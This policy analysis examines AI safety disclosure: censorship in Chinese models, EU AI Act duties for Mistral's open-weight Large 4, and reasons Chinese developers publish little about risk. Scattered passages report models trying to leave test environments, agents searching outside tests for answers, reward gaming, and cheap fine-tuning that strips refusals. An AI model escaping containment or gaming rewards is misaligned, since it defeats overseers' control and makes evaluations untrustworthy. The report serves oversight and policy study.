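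The evidence therefore supports asking all developers, not only Chinese ones, to report their models' political behaviour. Anthropic has published a score of 94% on its own test of Claude's political even-handedness, but an average can hide important exceptions. In the Oversight Board's test, Claude Sonnet 4 refused every request for a flyer about Xi and fulfilled every request for one about Trump.

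China's public content rules tell users what general kind of censorship to expect, but not how much of it a particular model has. Alibaba released both Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 while these rules were in force, yet Qwen3 refuses some questions that Qwen2.5 answers. Qwen2.5 will discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre in several languages.

### What developers have disclosed

DeepSeek and Alibaba have published a few hints of political censorship. In the first R1 paper, DeepSeek attributed extra refusals to safety training but did not say which subjects they involved. Its later safety report has a category for threats to national security, and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard report has one for politically sensitive topics.

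Moonshot's red-teaming of Kimi K2 had no separate category for political censorship, and DeepSeek's V4 report, Kimi K3's launch post and GLM-5.3's model card have no safety section. These documents are only part of what the companies have published, and they could mention censorship briefly under another heading, so some Chinese developers may still have disclosed it.

A sufficient disclosure could fit on one page of a model card:

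- The content rules the developer trained the model to follow, and the stage of training at which it did so.
- Rates of refusal, false answers and official talking points on a public set of political questions, with results for each major language.
- Separate results for the downloadable weights and the hosted service, since a filter or web search can change the answers.
- Results on similar questions about other countries, to distinguish political censorship from general caution.
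- Any effect on unrelated work, such as the security of code written for a customer in a sensitive region.
- The name of the original model, if the developer built on someone else's weights.

Pan and Xu have published their 145 questions, so a developer would not have to write its own. Asking each question ten times in Chinese and ten times in English would produce 2,900 answers, a small job for a frontier model developer. Checking the answers for accuracy would take longer, but a count of refusals alone would miss confident false answers, such as a false biography of Liu Xiaobo.

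## Mistral and what European law requires of open-weight releases

The European Union's AI Act exempts many open-weight developers from reporting their test results, but not if their model is capable enough to pose a "systemic risk". Developers send most of the evidence the Act requires to the regulator, which must keep it confidential. Mistral, the leading European developer of open-weight models, probably has much heavier duties for Large 4 than for Large 3.

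### Duties on every model

The Act covers general-purpose models placed on the EU market, including weights offered for download. The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives 10²³ training operations as a guide to which models count as general-purpose. Every flagship from a major developer is far above that. The European Commission's *Article 53* sets out four duties:

| Duty | Recipient | Does an open-source release escape it? |
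|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation, including test methods and evaluation results | The Commission's AI Office and national authorities, on request | Yes |
| Information on the model's capabilities and limits | Companies building on the model | Yes |
| Policy for complying with copyright law | None specified | No |
| Summary of the training content | The public | No |

The exemption removes the two duties most relevant to safety. To qualify, a developer must publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model, but need not publish any test results. BDO's *Navigating the AI Act* explains that the exemption exists because open-source models can boost research and innovation and ensure transparency. This reasoning resembles the argument that outsiders can test the weights for themselves.

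The exemption also depends on the licence, which must let people use, modify and distribute the model freely. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a licence does not qualify if it requires a separate commercial agreement for particular uses. Mistral released Large 3 under Apache 2.0, which qualifies. Large 4 has a modified MIT licence, and KIberblick reports that anyone offering the model as a service needs a commercial licence from Mistral. Large 4 therefore probably falls outside the exemption even if it poses no systemic risk. Meta's Muse Spark Open and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose licences have similar conditions, would have the same problem.

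### When the exemption ends

A model counts as a systemic-risk model if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models, or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission's *Article 51* adds a presumption that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53, meets the first condition.

The developer must notify the Commission when a model reaches the threshold, or when it learns that the model will. The developer can contest the classification by submitting evidence that the model lacks such capabilities or presents no systemic risk, according to Quinn Emanuel's *EU AI Act obligations on general purpose AI model providers*.

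Developers of systemic-risk models must evaluate them (including with adversarial tests), reduce their risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. An open licence doesn't remove any of these duties. The preamble to the Act says early notice is especially important for models that will be open-source because compliance measures may be harder to apply after release, a reason close to the irreversibility argument.

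The Act will rarely apply to people who tamper with a model, so the original developer has to consider tampering before release. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model at the threshold of 10²⁵ operations, that is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Removing a model's refusals can take far less compute and cost only tens of dollars.

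### What the Code of Practice adds

Developers can use the voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. It has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The third, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), applies only to systemic-risk models.

A signatory gives the AI Office two main documents. The first is its safety framework, which sets out how it will assess risks and decide which are acceptable. The second is a report on each model, due by the time the model goes on the market, though the office can allow a short delay. The report must describe the evaluations and safeguards and include any reports by outside evaluators. It must also justify the decision to release the model and describe the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. For an open-weight model, one condition might be a new fine-tuning method that takes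 little compute and restores a skill the developer had removed.

The public receives less, because signatories publish summaries of the framework and model reports only when needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. They can leave out commercially sensitive material and details that would weaken their safeguards if published. A developer can also skip the public summary of a model report if the model is at least as safe as one it has already assessed fully.

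Several provisions bear directly on open release:

- Safeguards must hold up against attacks such as jailbreaks and harmful fine-tuning, taking into account how the developer distributes the model.
- Evaluators should try as hard to bring out a model's abilities as the relevant attackers realistically could. If those attackers can fine-tune the weights, this comes close to requiring a worst-case fine-tuning study like OpenAI's.
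- One suggested safeguard is staged access, which can include not publishing the weights at first.
- The duty to protect the weights from theft ends when the developer publishes them.

Signatories to the Code must also consider, as far as they can foresee, the software around a model and the computing power available to people running it. A developer publishing weights can easily foresee that some people will run them without filters, so a report that assessed only the developer's own chatbot would not meet this requirement.

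Even under the Code, a model remains difficult to monitor after its weights are public. Özcan and colleagues write that the Code encourages developers to concentrate instead on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to businesses building on the model.

Mistral signed the Code in July 2025, according to Europe Alternatives' directory entry *Mistral AI*. The Commission's list of signatories noted a partial signature only for xAI, which accepted just the safety chapter, so Mistral appears to have accepted all three chapters. However, the safety chapter requires something of Mistral only if one of its models counts as a systemic risk.

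### Classifying Large 3 and Large 4

Training compute is usually estimated at six operations per active parameter per token. Mistral has disclosed the number of active parameters and chips for both models, but not how much text it used or how long training took. The table shows what each model would have needed to reach 10²⁵ operations.

| | Large 3 | Large 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters (disclosed) | 41 billion | 49 to 52 billion |
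| Processors (disclosed) | 3,000 Nvidia H200 | 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell |
| Training text needed (calculated) | 41 trillion tokens | 32 to 34 trillion tokens |
| Training time needed (estimated) | 96 days | 30 days |

The times are calculated by assuming that each H200 has a theoretical top speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second, that each Grace Blackwell processor has one of 2.5 × 10¹⁵, and that the chips ran at 40% of those speeds. Both times would be longer if the chips ran less efficiently.

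Large 3 may well be below the threshold, because reaching it would have required more training text than the 33 trillion tokens that DeepSeek used for the newer V4-Pro. Mistral lists the model as a "General Purpose AI Model", without the words "with systemic risk", which suggests that the company also concluded it is below the threshold.

Large 4 is more likely to be above the threshold. It would exceed it if it was trained on about as much text as V4-Pro, and later training also counts toward the total. Mistral added three weeks of reinforcement learning between the preview and the release, according to *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* (2026). This would have added about 7 × 10²⁴ operations if it had used every chip as efficiently as the earlier training, but reinforcement learning usually uses hardware less efficiently. KIberblick found no statement in Mistral's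 documents about how Large 4 is classified.

Mistral Large 2, an older model, probably did cross the threshold. *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules*, a Hugging Face guide, lists it among the models above the threshold. Large 2 came out in 2024 and used all of its 123 billion parameters on every token, so it needed much more computation per token than Large 3. Because Large 2 was already on the market when the rules took effect, Mistral has until August 2027 to bring it into compliance.

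### What Mistral published

Mistral released Large 3 on 2 December 2025. Its announcement gives the model's size, hardware and licence and calls it one of the best permissively licensed open-weight models in the world. Mistral's legal website has a documentation file for download. The Future of Life Institute looked for dangerous-capability evaluations six months after the release and found none.

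This continued an established pattern. In 2025, Özcan and colleagues noted that Mistral had published a framework for moderating users' inputs but no further capability testing. Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report*, which covers the Medium 3 model, gives the company no points for the first 26 disclosures, which cover subjects including training data, computing power and energy. DeepSeek earned four of the first 15. Mistral's policy that "we do not communicate on our training datasets" is hard to reconcile with the duty to publish a training summary, which applies even to exempt models released since August 2025.

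Mistral handled Large 4 more carefully. It opened the preview on 6 October 2026 and planned to release the weights after completing security tests, according to ITPro's *Meet Le Chonk*. Cybernews' *Mistral Le Chonk AI model tests Europe's AI ambitions* gave the release date as 27 October, and the weights came out two days after that. Computertrends' *Mistral uvádí Large 4, svůj zatím nejvýkonnější model s otevřenými váhami* reported that, in the meantime, cybersecurity companies, other partners and state institutions tested a version with less moderation and stronger hacking skills.

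Testing a less restricted version is sensible because that version is closer to what an attacker could make from the weights. But Mistral was still training the model at the time. Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* quotes the company calling the training run "still in flight". If the partners tested only the preview, they did not test the model that people later downloaded. The difference in hacking ability may be small, since Large 4 scored 50% on a common cyber index in preview and 51% at release.

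Mistral reported that Large 4 refused an average of 96.6% of malicious requests, which it called the highest rate for any open model. KIberblick describes these requests as cyberattacks, while the Russian report names three general benchmarks of harmful requests: JailbreakBench, StrongREJECT and AgentHarm. If the Russian report is right, the model could have refused fewer hacking requests than the average suggests. In either case, the figure applies to the model as shipped, and Mistral warns businesses running their own copies that the weights do not include its API's safeguards.

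Mistral also acknowledges that Large 4 could make real attacks easier and says it adjusted its safeguards accordingly. To judge that decision, readers would need to know what the partners found, how capable the less restricted version was and what result would have stopped the release. The weights appeared before the technical report, which could include this information.

### Mistral's view of frontier risk

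Cybernews reports that Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, dismissed as self-serving American AI executives' warnings that AI could threaten humanity's existence. The Future of Life Institute concluded that Mistral's leaders consistently downplay frontier risk and have not set out a strategy for controlling advanced AI. Mistral did not return the institute's questionnaire, so it may have missed out on some credit for unpublished work.

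Mensch's suspicion has some basis, since closed laboratories can gain from rules that hinder open rivals. But a warning can be true whatever the motives of the people giving it, and Mistral has seen some worrying behaviour itself. Pierre Stock, its vice president of science, told Reuters that Large 4 had tried to go beyond its testing environment. He called this expected and said Mistral had prevented it. Publishing how often the model tried this would help anyone planning to give it access to a company network.

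Mistral takes hacking more seriously, but mainly as a reason to release the model's weights. It argues that a closed provider's refusals can block legitimate security research, and that losing access to a model during an attack is dangerous. An independent test in which models had to reproduce and then repair a real software flaw supports the first point. Large 4 scored 82%, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 0% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 1%, after declining some tasks. The result also shows that Large 4 will do work that closed developers consider too risky to offer everyone, and attackers as well as defenders can use a reproduced flaw.

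### Whether private reports explain the thin record

If Large 3 is below the threshold, its open-source licence exempts Mistral from supplying evaluation results even to the AI Office. There is therefore little legal reason to expect that Mistral has given the Office evidence about the model that the public cannot see, though it might have.

The explanation is more plausible for Large 4. Without the exemption, Mistral must be able to give the AI Office its evaluation results on request. If the model also poses a systemic risk, the Code calls for a full report by the time of release. The Act requires authorities to keep what they receive confidential, so a substantial file could exist without being public.

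Confidentiality binds the authorities, though, and Mistral can still publish its own results. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google face the same European duties and publish long reports on severe risks. The Code also calls for a public summary for a systemic-risk model in many cases. A private report could show that Mistral did the work, but Mistral would still have chosen to publish so little.

### Chinese models in Europe

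The Act applies to any developer, wherever located, that places a model on the EU market, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). It covers open-weight models more clearly than China's filing system does, because offering a model for download can count as placing it on the market even if the developer runs no service in Europe.

How much a Chinese developer owes depends on the same calculation. Tom's Hardware lists the active parameters of several models and their scores on a general index, on which the Large 4 preview scored 38:

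| Model | Active parameters | Training text needed to reach 10²⁵ operations | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 104 billion | 16 trillion tokens | 44 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (August version) | 49 billion | 34 trillion tokens | 36 |
| Xiaomi MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 42 billion | 40 trillion tokens | 46 |
| GLM-5.3 | 40 billion | 42 trillion tokens | 45 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 16 billion | 104 trillion tokens | 39 |

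DeepSeek's figure of 33 trillion training tokens implies that the original V4-Pro used 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations, 3% below the European threshold. That excludes reinforcement learning, which also counts, so the true total is probably above the threshold. Kimi K3 would cross the threshold with less than half as much training text. Epoch AI estimates that the largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, roughly twice the threshold. For a model of that size, the absence of public dangerous-capability results raises a legal question as well as an ethical one, although the developer may have reported to the AI Office privately.

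Computing power is a poor measure of capability here. V4.1-Flash outscores V4-Pro with a third as many parameters per token, and it would have to be trained on an implausible amount of text to reach 10²⁵ operations. The Commission can still designate a model below that threshold, taking into account factors such as its size, training data and range of inputs and outputs. The European Commission's *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act* describes the threshold as "currently under review".

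Foreign developers must normally appoint a representative in the EU before offering a model there, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 54 Authorised Representatives of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* sets out. BDO notes that the open-source exemption also removes this duty. A Chinese laboratory that releases a model under an MIT licence, below the systemic-risk threshold, must therefore provide only a copyright policy and a public training summary, and the AI Office may have no contact in Europe from whom to request more information.

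In August 2026, Mistral began offering Z.ai's GLM-5.3, whose model card has no safety section. Mistral can add filters and monitoring to the version it hosts, but customers still depend on Z.ai to learn what it tested before release.

### The Commission's powers

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents from developers, evaluate their models and fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. For open weights, an order could stop further official downloads but would not affect copies already downloaded.

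Outsiders can't easily judge how actively the Commission has used these powers, because it can request documents without announcing it. But the Act requires it to publish a list of systemic-risk models, according to Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers*. An up-to-date list would show whether Large 4, V4-Pro and Kimi K3 count as systemic-risk models, and so whether their developers owe the AI Office a risk assessment. KIberblick reports that Mistral said ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, is testing the hacking abilities of open and closed models. If ENISA published results for each model, European users would have safety evidence that did not depend on the developer.

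## Why Chinese developers publish little about risk

Chinese AI companies have published safety results for very few of their models. SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, reviewed 857 releases by nine leading developers between 2021 and 15 September 2026 and found a safety result tied to a specific model for 31 (3.6%), according to The Indian Express's *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. Only nine of the 31 had results by launch day.

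The percentage somewhat overstates how little Chinese developers publish. According to Arab48, SemiAnalysis counted each size and version of a model separately and did not credit the smaller ones with a flagship's results. SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American companies, and it cautioned that companies may have run tests without publishing them.

Companies might not test for severe harm because they lack staff and computing power, or because they think the danger is remote. Or they might test but keep the results private because the regulator wants other evidence, customers don't ask, or a bad result could cause trouble with a government. Few companies have given their reasons, so each explanation is based mostly on inference from what they did.

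### Z.ai's own account

Z.ai was the only Chinese company to answer the Future of Life Institute's questionnaire for its July 2026 index. Its answers come from an interested party but are unusually specific.

| Subject | Z.ai | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | None published yet | Published, still putting it into practice |
| Technical safety staff | "10+", working on immediate product safety | Several research teams, no number given |
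| Written policy on notifying authorities of an unacceptably risky model | Yes, regulator only | None |
| Plan for keeping human-level AI under control | Internal | Published |
| Fine-tuning for dangerous tasks before the latest release | Apparently in one field, deception and autonomy | None for GPT-5.5, but done for gpt-oss |

Z.ai's notification policy is the best direct evidence that it reports to the state instead of the public. Z.ai did not choose the questionnaire option of telling the regulator and later making a public statement. OpenAI has no written duty to tell anyone, so Z.ai has made the firmer commitment on this point.

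Z.ai gave a different reason for keeping its plan for controlling advanced AI private, saying that the field was developing rapidly and that many uncertainties remained about the solutions. The reason is weak, since other companies publish their plans and revise them. Still, it suggests that regulation is not the whole explanation even for Z.ai.

The answer on fine-tuning suggests that Z.ai has done more testing than its documents show. However, the testing described in that answer does not cover biology or hacking, and Z.ai's model cards do not include its results.

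### Two sets of promises

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Zhipu, as Z.ai was then called, was the only Chinese company among them, and MiniMax joined later. Signatories promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also promised to be open about how they carried it out, unless this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the public benefit. They could share details that were too sensitive to publish with their home governments.

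These exceptions would allow Z.ai to send detailed test results only to Chinese officials, but they do not excuse it from publishing a framework. More than a year after the deadline, Z.ai told the institute that it had not published one. Mistral signed the same commitments in Seoul and has not published one either, so a Chinese company's failure to do so is not by itself evidence of a cause specific to China.

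China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance published a separate set of commitments in December 2024. Several Chinese developers signed them, and the Future of Life Institute gave DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai some credit for signing relevant safety commitments. The signatories promised to red-team their models and to be more open about the models' abilities and limits. The commitments were vaguer about disclosure than the Seoul commitments and set no date for publishing danger thresholds.

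The Chinese promise is so loose that it is hard to break. DeepSeek could argue that it kept the promise both when it published R1's safety results in Nature and when it described V4's limits in general terms. One of the institute's reviewers dismissed such commitments as "generic and used only as a reference".

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* gave Zhipu (now Z.ai) and DeepSeek failing overall grades. A year later, DeepSeek failed again and Z.ai received a D-. The reviewers considered Z.ai more transparent than its Chinese peers, but neither company had produced a framework despite the two signatures.

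### What the state asks for

Chinese companies have good reason to satisfy their regulator first. The Future of Life Institute lists penalties that include fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover, suspension of the service, and removal from app stores. Not publishing a voluntary risk report carries no penalty. The institute suggests that differences in regulation may "at least in part" explain why Chinese companies make so few voluntary commitments.

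State rules can also redirect information that a company was willing to publish. Z.ai had listed software flaws found by GLM-5.3 on its website, saying that all were already public. Colville reports in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that the list has since disappeared and that Z.ai now says on the site that future findings will go through state databases. He infers that the government controls such disclosures, which is reasonable because Chinese rules govern how companies disclose vulnerabilities.

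Regulation does not seem to be the main cause, because companies under the same rules publish different amounts. Colville compared what Chinese developers had written about agents misbehaving in training, and found DeepSeek the most forthcoming and MiniMax the most opaque. Chinese rules also evidently allow companies to publish unflattering results. In late September, Alibaba published a comparison of how often models tried to leave a test environment to find answers. GLM-5.3 tried most often, but Alibaba reported that its own Qwen3.8 also tried.

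Chinese regulation also cannot explain why some developers elsewhere publish little about risk. Mistral and the American company xAI both received failing overall grades in the July index, although Chinese regulators oversee neither company.

Chinese authorities do not ask for dangerous-capability tests, and this may matter more than the filing rules. American companies send models to government institutes before release and report some of the findings. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5, for example, describes biological and cyber tests by CAISI and cyber tests by the UK institute. China launched its counterpart, a network called the China AI Safety and Development Association, in February 2025. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) found in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* that it mainly represented China abroad and did not appear set up to test models. Chinese developers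 therefore had no equivalent institute to test their models and supply findings for their model cards.

### Staff and computing power

Z.ai has about ten people working on jailbreaks and filters, and a team like that would struggle to run a serious biological evaluation alone. Meta hired SecureBio, Deloitte and two other organisations for its biosecurity work on Muse Spark. Chinese companies may find it harder to hire such Western specialists, though Shanghai AI Laboratory has run biological tests in China.

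US chip controls also make computing power scarce, and processors used for testing can't be used for training or serving customers. But most tests need very little computing power. The cost of AISI's network tests is trivial compared with the roughly $200 million that Takshashila Institution's *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026) gives as the cost of training a frontier open-weight model.

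Resources alone do not explain how much companies report about risk. Alibaba is far richer than Z.ai but reported less about severe risks. xAI faces no chip controls, but the institute's reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team there. Moonshot AI is an even stronger counterexample. Despite its shortage of computing power, it trained a second version of Kimi K3.1 Pro to measure the effect of its data removal, which takes much more computing power than running a benchmark.

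Limited resources may well explain why smaller companies lack thorough biological tests, but not why Z.ai withheld the details of a final round of safety evaluations that it says it completed.

### What customers reward

Chinese companies give weights away to win users. ChinaTalk says openness has earned them trust, brand recognition and worldwide adoption at the expense of revenue. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) adds that open models make AI cheap to deploy in China's factories and logistics networks. Factories choosing a model have reason to care about price and reliability, but other people bear the risk that someone will misuse the same weights.

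This explanation fits the documents well. Developers give long lists of benchmark scores, and Z.ai presented even its hacking results as achievements. MiniMax has written candidly about models gaming their rewards when proving theorems or playing chatbot characters, a problem that affects the quality of its product, but Colville found nothing from the company on whether its agents had tried to escape their test environments.

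The lack of customer demand is a better explanation than the release of weights, because it applies to both open and closed models, and to Mistral as well. Releasing the weights is probably not the cause, since Alibaba kept Qwen 3.5 Max closed and reported no more about its dangers than about those of its open models.

Safety reports can also attract customers. In one article, the Chinese technology site Leikeji describes American safety reports as partly publicity timed to product launches, and says ordinary users tend to assume the worst of a company that publishes none. If many Chinese buyers thought this way, companies that published nothing would lose sales. Chinese developers still publish little, which suggests that few buyers think this way or that companies have not noticed.

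### Beliefs about danger

Some influential people in China accept that AI could cause severe harm but do not consider it urgent. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report in which a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk of losing control of human-level AI but gave it medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. A company that agreed would have little reason to spend money testing for that risk.

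Ignorance of the risks probably doesn't explain why Chinese developers publish little about them. Concordia's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) counted nearly 15 Chinese technical papers a month on frontier AI safety, including some on biological misuse and power-seeking. Sheehan and Singer's *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (2025) found that a roadmap from China's most influential AI standards body showed growing concern about the abuse of open-source models. But these sources mainly show what researchers and officials think, and executives may disagree.

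Executives' beliefs don't reliably predict what their companies publish. Mistral's leaders play down extreme risks, and the company reports little. Elon Musk supported a California AI safety bill, but his company xAI has also reported little. Tang Jie of Z.ai has said that the company is aiming for superintelligence and AI that improves itself, so he presumably thinks powerful AI is possible.

Developers may have held the narrower belief that their models were too far behind to add much danger. That belief fits the timing, and it was more plausible in 2025 than it is now. Developers who held it would start reporting on a field once their models became strong in it. After noticing that their models had become much better at hacking, Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights and Moonshot measured how much it had reduced K3.1 Pro's hacking skills. Neither published comparable work on biology.

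Moonshot's earlier record fits this less well, since the company reported red-teaming for Kimi K2 but reported none in its launch post for the much stronger K3.

### Trouble with Beijing or Washington

A Chinese developer could now face legal risk if it publishes evidence that its model is dangerous. According to Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, the draft export rules of 16 October 2026 would ban the export of AI with high success rates at writing and executing malicious code, escaping test environments or copying itself. A company that published such a result would give officials a reason to apply the ban to its own model.

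Moonshot did something close to that a week later, when it reported K3.1 Pro's exploit-writing score. It then released the weights before 15 November, when the public consultation closed according to *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026). The draft rules evidently did not stop Moonshot from publishing, though their exemption for technology already in public made an early release less risky. Moonshot may still have chosen its figures with officials in mind, since it presented the score as a reduction.

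American pressure began sooner. *Red Lines*, a US policy report from June 2026, argued that Chinese open-weight systems were a "serious and growing threat" to national security. Semafor's *Chinese open-weight models reignite AI safety debate* reports that the American government was threatening sanctions against Chinese AI companies over the summer. If a Chinese company announced that its model could help a novice make a pathogen, its American critics would quote it. None of the companies has cited American pressure as a reason for publishing so little, so its influence is conjecture.

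Political exposure is unlikely to have been the original cause, because Alibaba and MiniMax had already left dangerous-capability results out of their technical reports in the spring and summer of 2025, well before these threats. Political pressure could also encourage disclosure, since a company accused of recklessness benefits from showing that it has taken precautions. Moonshot's report on K3.1 Pro would serve that purpose.

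China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues more broadly that the Communist Party's political goals severely constrain individual companies and scientists. This argument is most persuasive for subjects such as political censorship and less so for hacking and biology, since Shanghai AI Laboratory has published a roughly 100-page assessment of some 20 models, according to the newsletter Import AI. However, the laboratory is state-backed and may have more freedom than a company.

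### Tests that stay private

According to Arab48, DeepSeek says in a public document that it runs safety evaluations and adversarial tests and is developing internal systems for managing risk. Z.ai makes similar claims in its survey answers.

Companies running tests without publishing them is a good explanation for the missing refusal rates, but a much more speculative one for the missing evaluations of severe harm. If companies are holding back finished tests, results should appear quickly when someone with influence asks for them. This seems to have happened when Nature's reviewers examined DeepSeek's R1, but the results covered only harmful answers and jailbreaks, not biological or cyber capability.

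Companies also choose what to reveal about incidents. DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Z.ai have all described agents using network access to look for answers outside a test, but none has reported an agent breaking out of a properly secured environment. Colville notes that Chinese rules require companies to report serious incidents to the authorities but not to the public, so outsiders might not learn of such a case. American federal law has no comprehensive public-reporting requirement either, and the public first heard about the OpenAI attack in July from its victim, Hugging Face.

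Zeng Yi directs an AI safety institute under Beijing's city government. In a Communist Party newspaper on 30 September, he warned that hiding problems in "information silos" would help make a Chernobyl-scale AI disaster a matter of time.

### What would separate the explanations

Weak demand for public evidence about severe harm fits the most cases. Neither regulators nor customers press Chinese developers for it, and Mistral's record suggests that a company outside China will also publish little without such pressure. The belief that weaker models are harmless is consistent with the recent focus on hacking. A shortage of specialists probably also limits what developers publish about biological risk. A shortage of computing power and fear of governments explain less, although fear may matter more if the export rules take effect.

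Chinese developers were already changing their practices in the autumn of 2026. Concordia AI (2026) released its latest *State of AI Safety in China* report on 14 July, and its newsletters since then have covered GLM-5.3's staged release, Moonshot's limits on hacking and a new safety department at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. These changes came too close together, and too soon after American threats and a jump in the models' hacking skills, for anyone to tell which cause mattered most.

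Several future events would be more informative:

- **A legal demand.** If the European Commission classifies Kimi K3 as a systemic-risk model, Moonshot will owe it a risk assessment. A full report within weeks would suggest that the tests already existed, while a delay of many months would point to a lack of staff or earlier testing.
- **A demanding customer.** Z.ai sells its models through Amazon's cloud service, according to The Straits Times. If large foreign buyers began to require risk reports and Z.ai promptly published them, commercial incentives would look decisive.
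- **The final export rules.** If Chinese developers stop publishing hacking scores once the rules are in force, while continuing to publish other benchmarks, fear of the rules would be the likeliest reason.
- **A jump in biological skill.** Developers who had stayed silent because their models were too weak should begin reporting biological tests when a Chinese model catches up with the best closed ones. If they still publish nothing, that belief was probably not what held them back.
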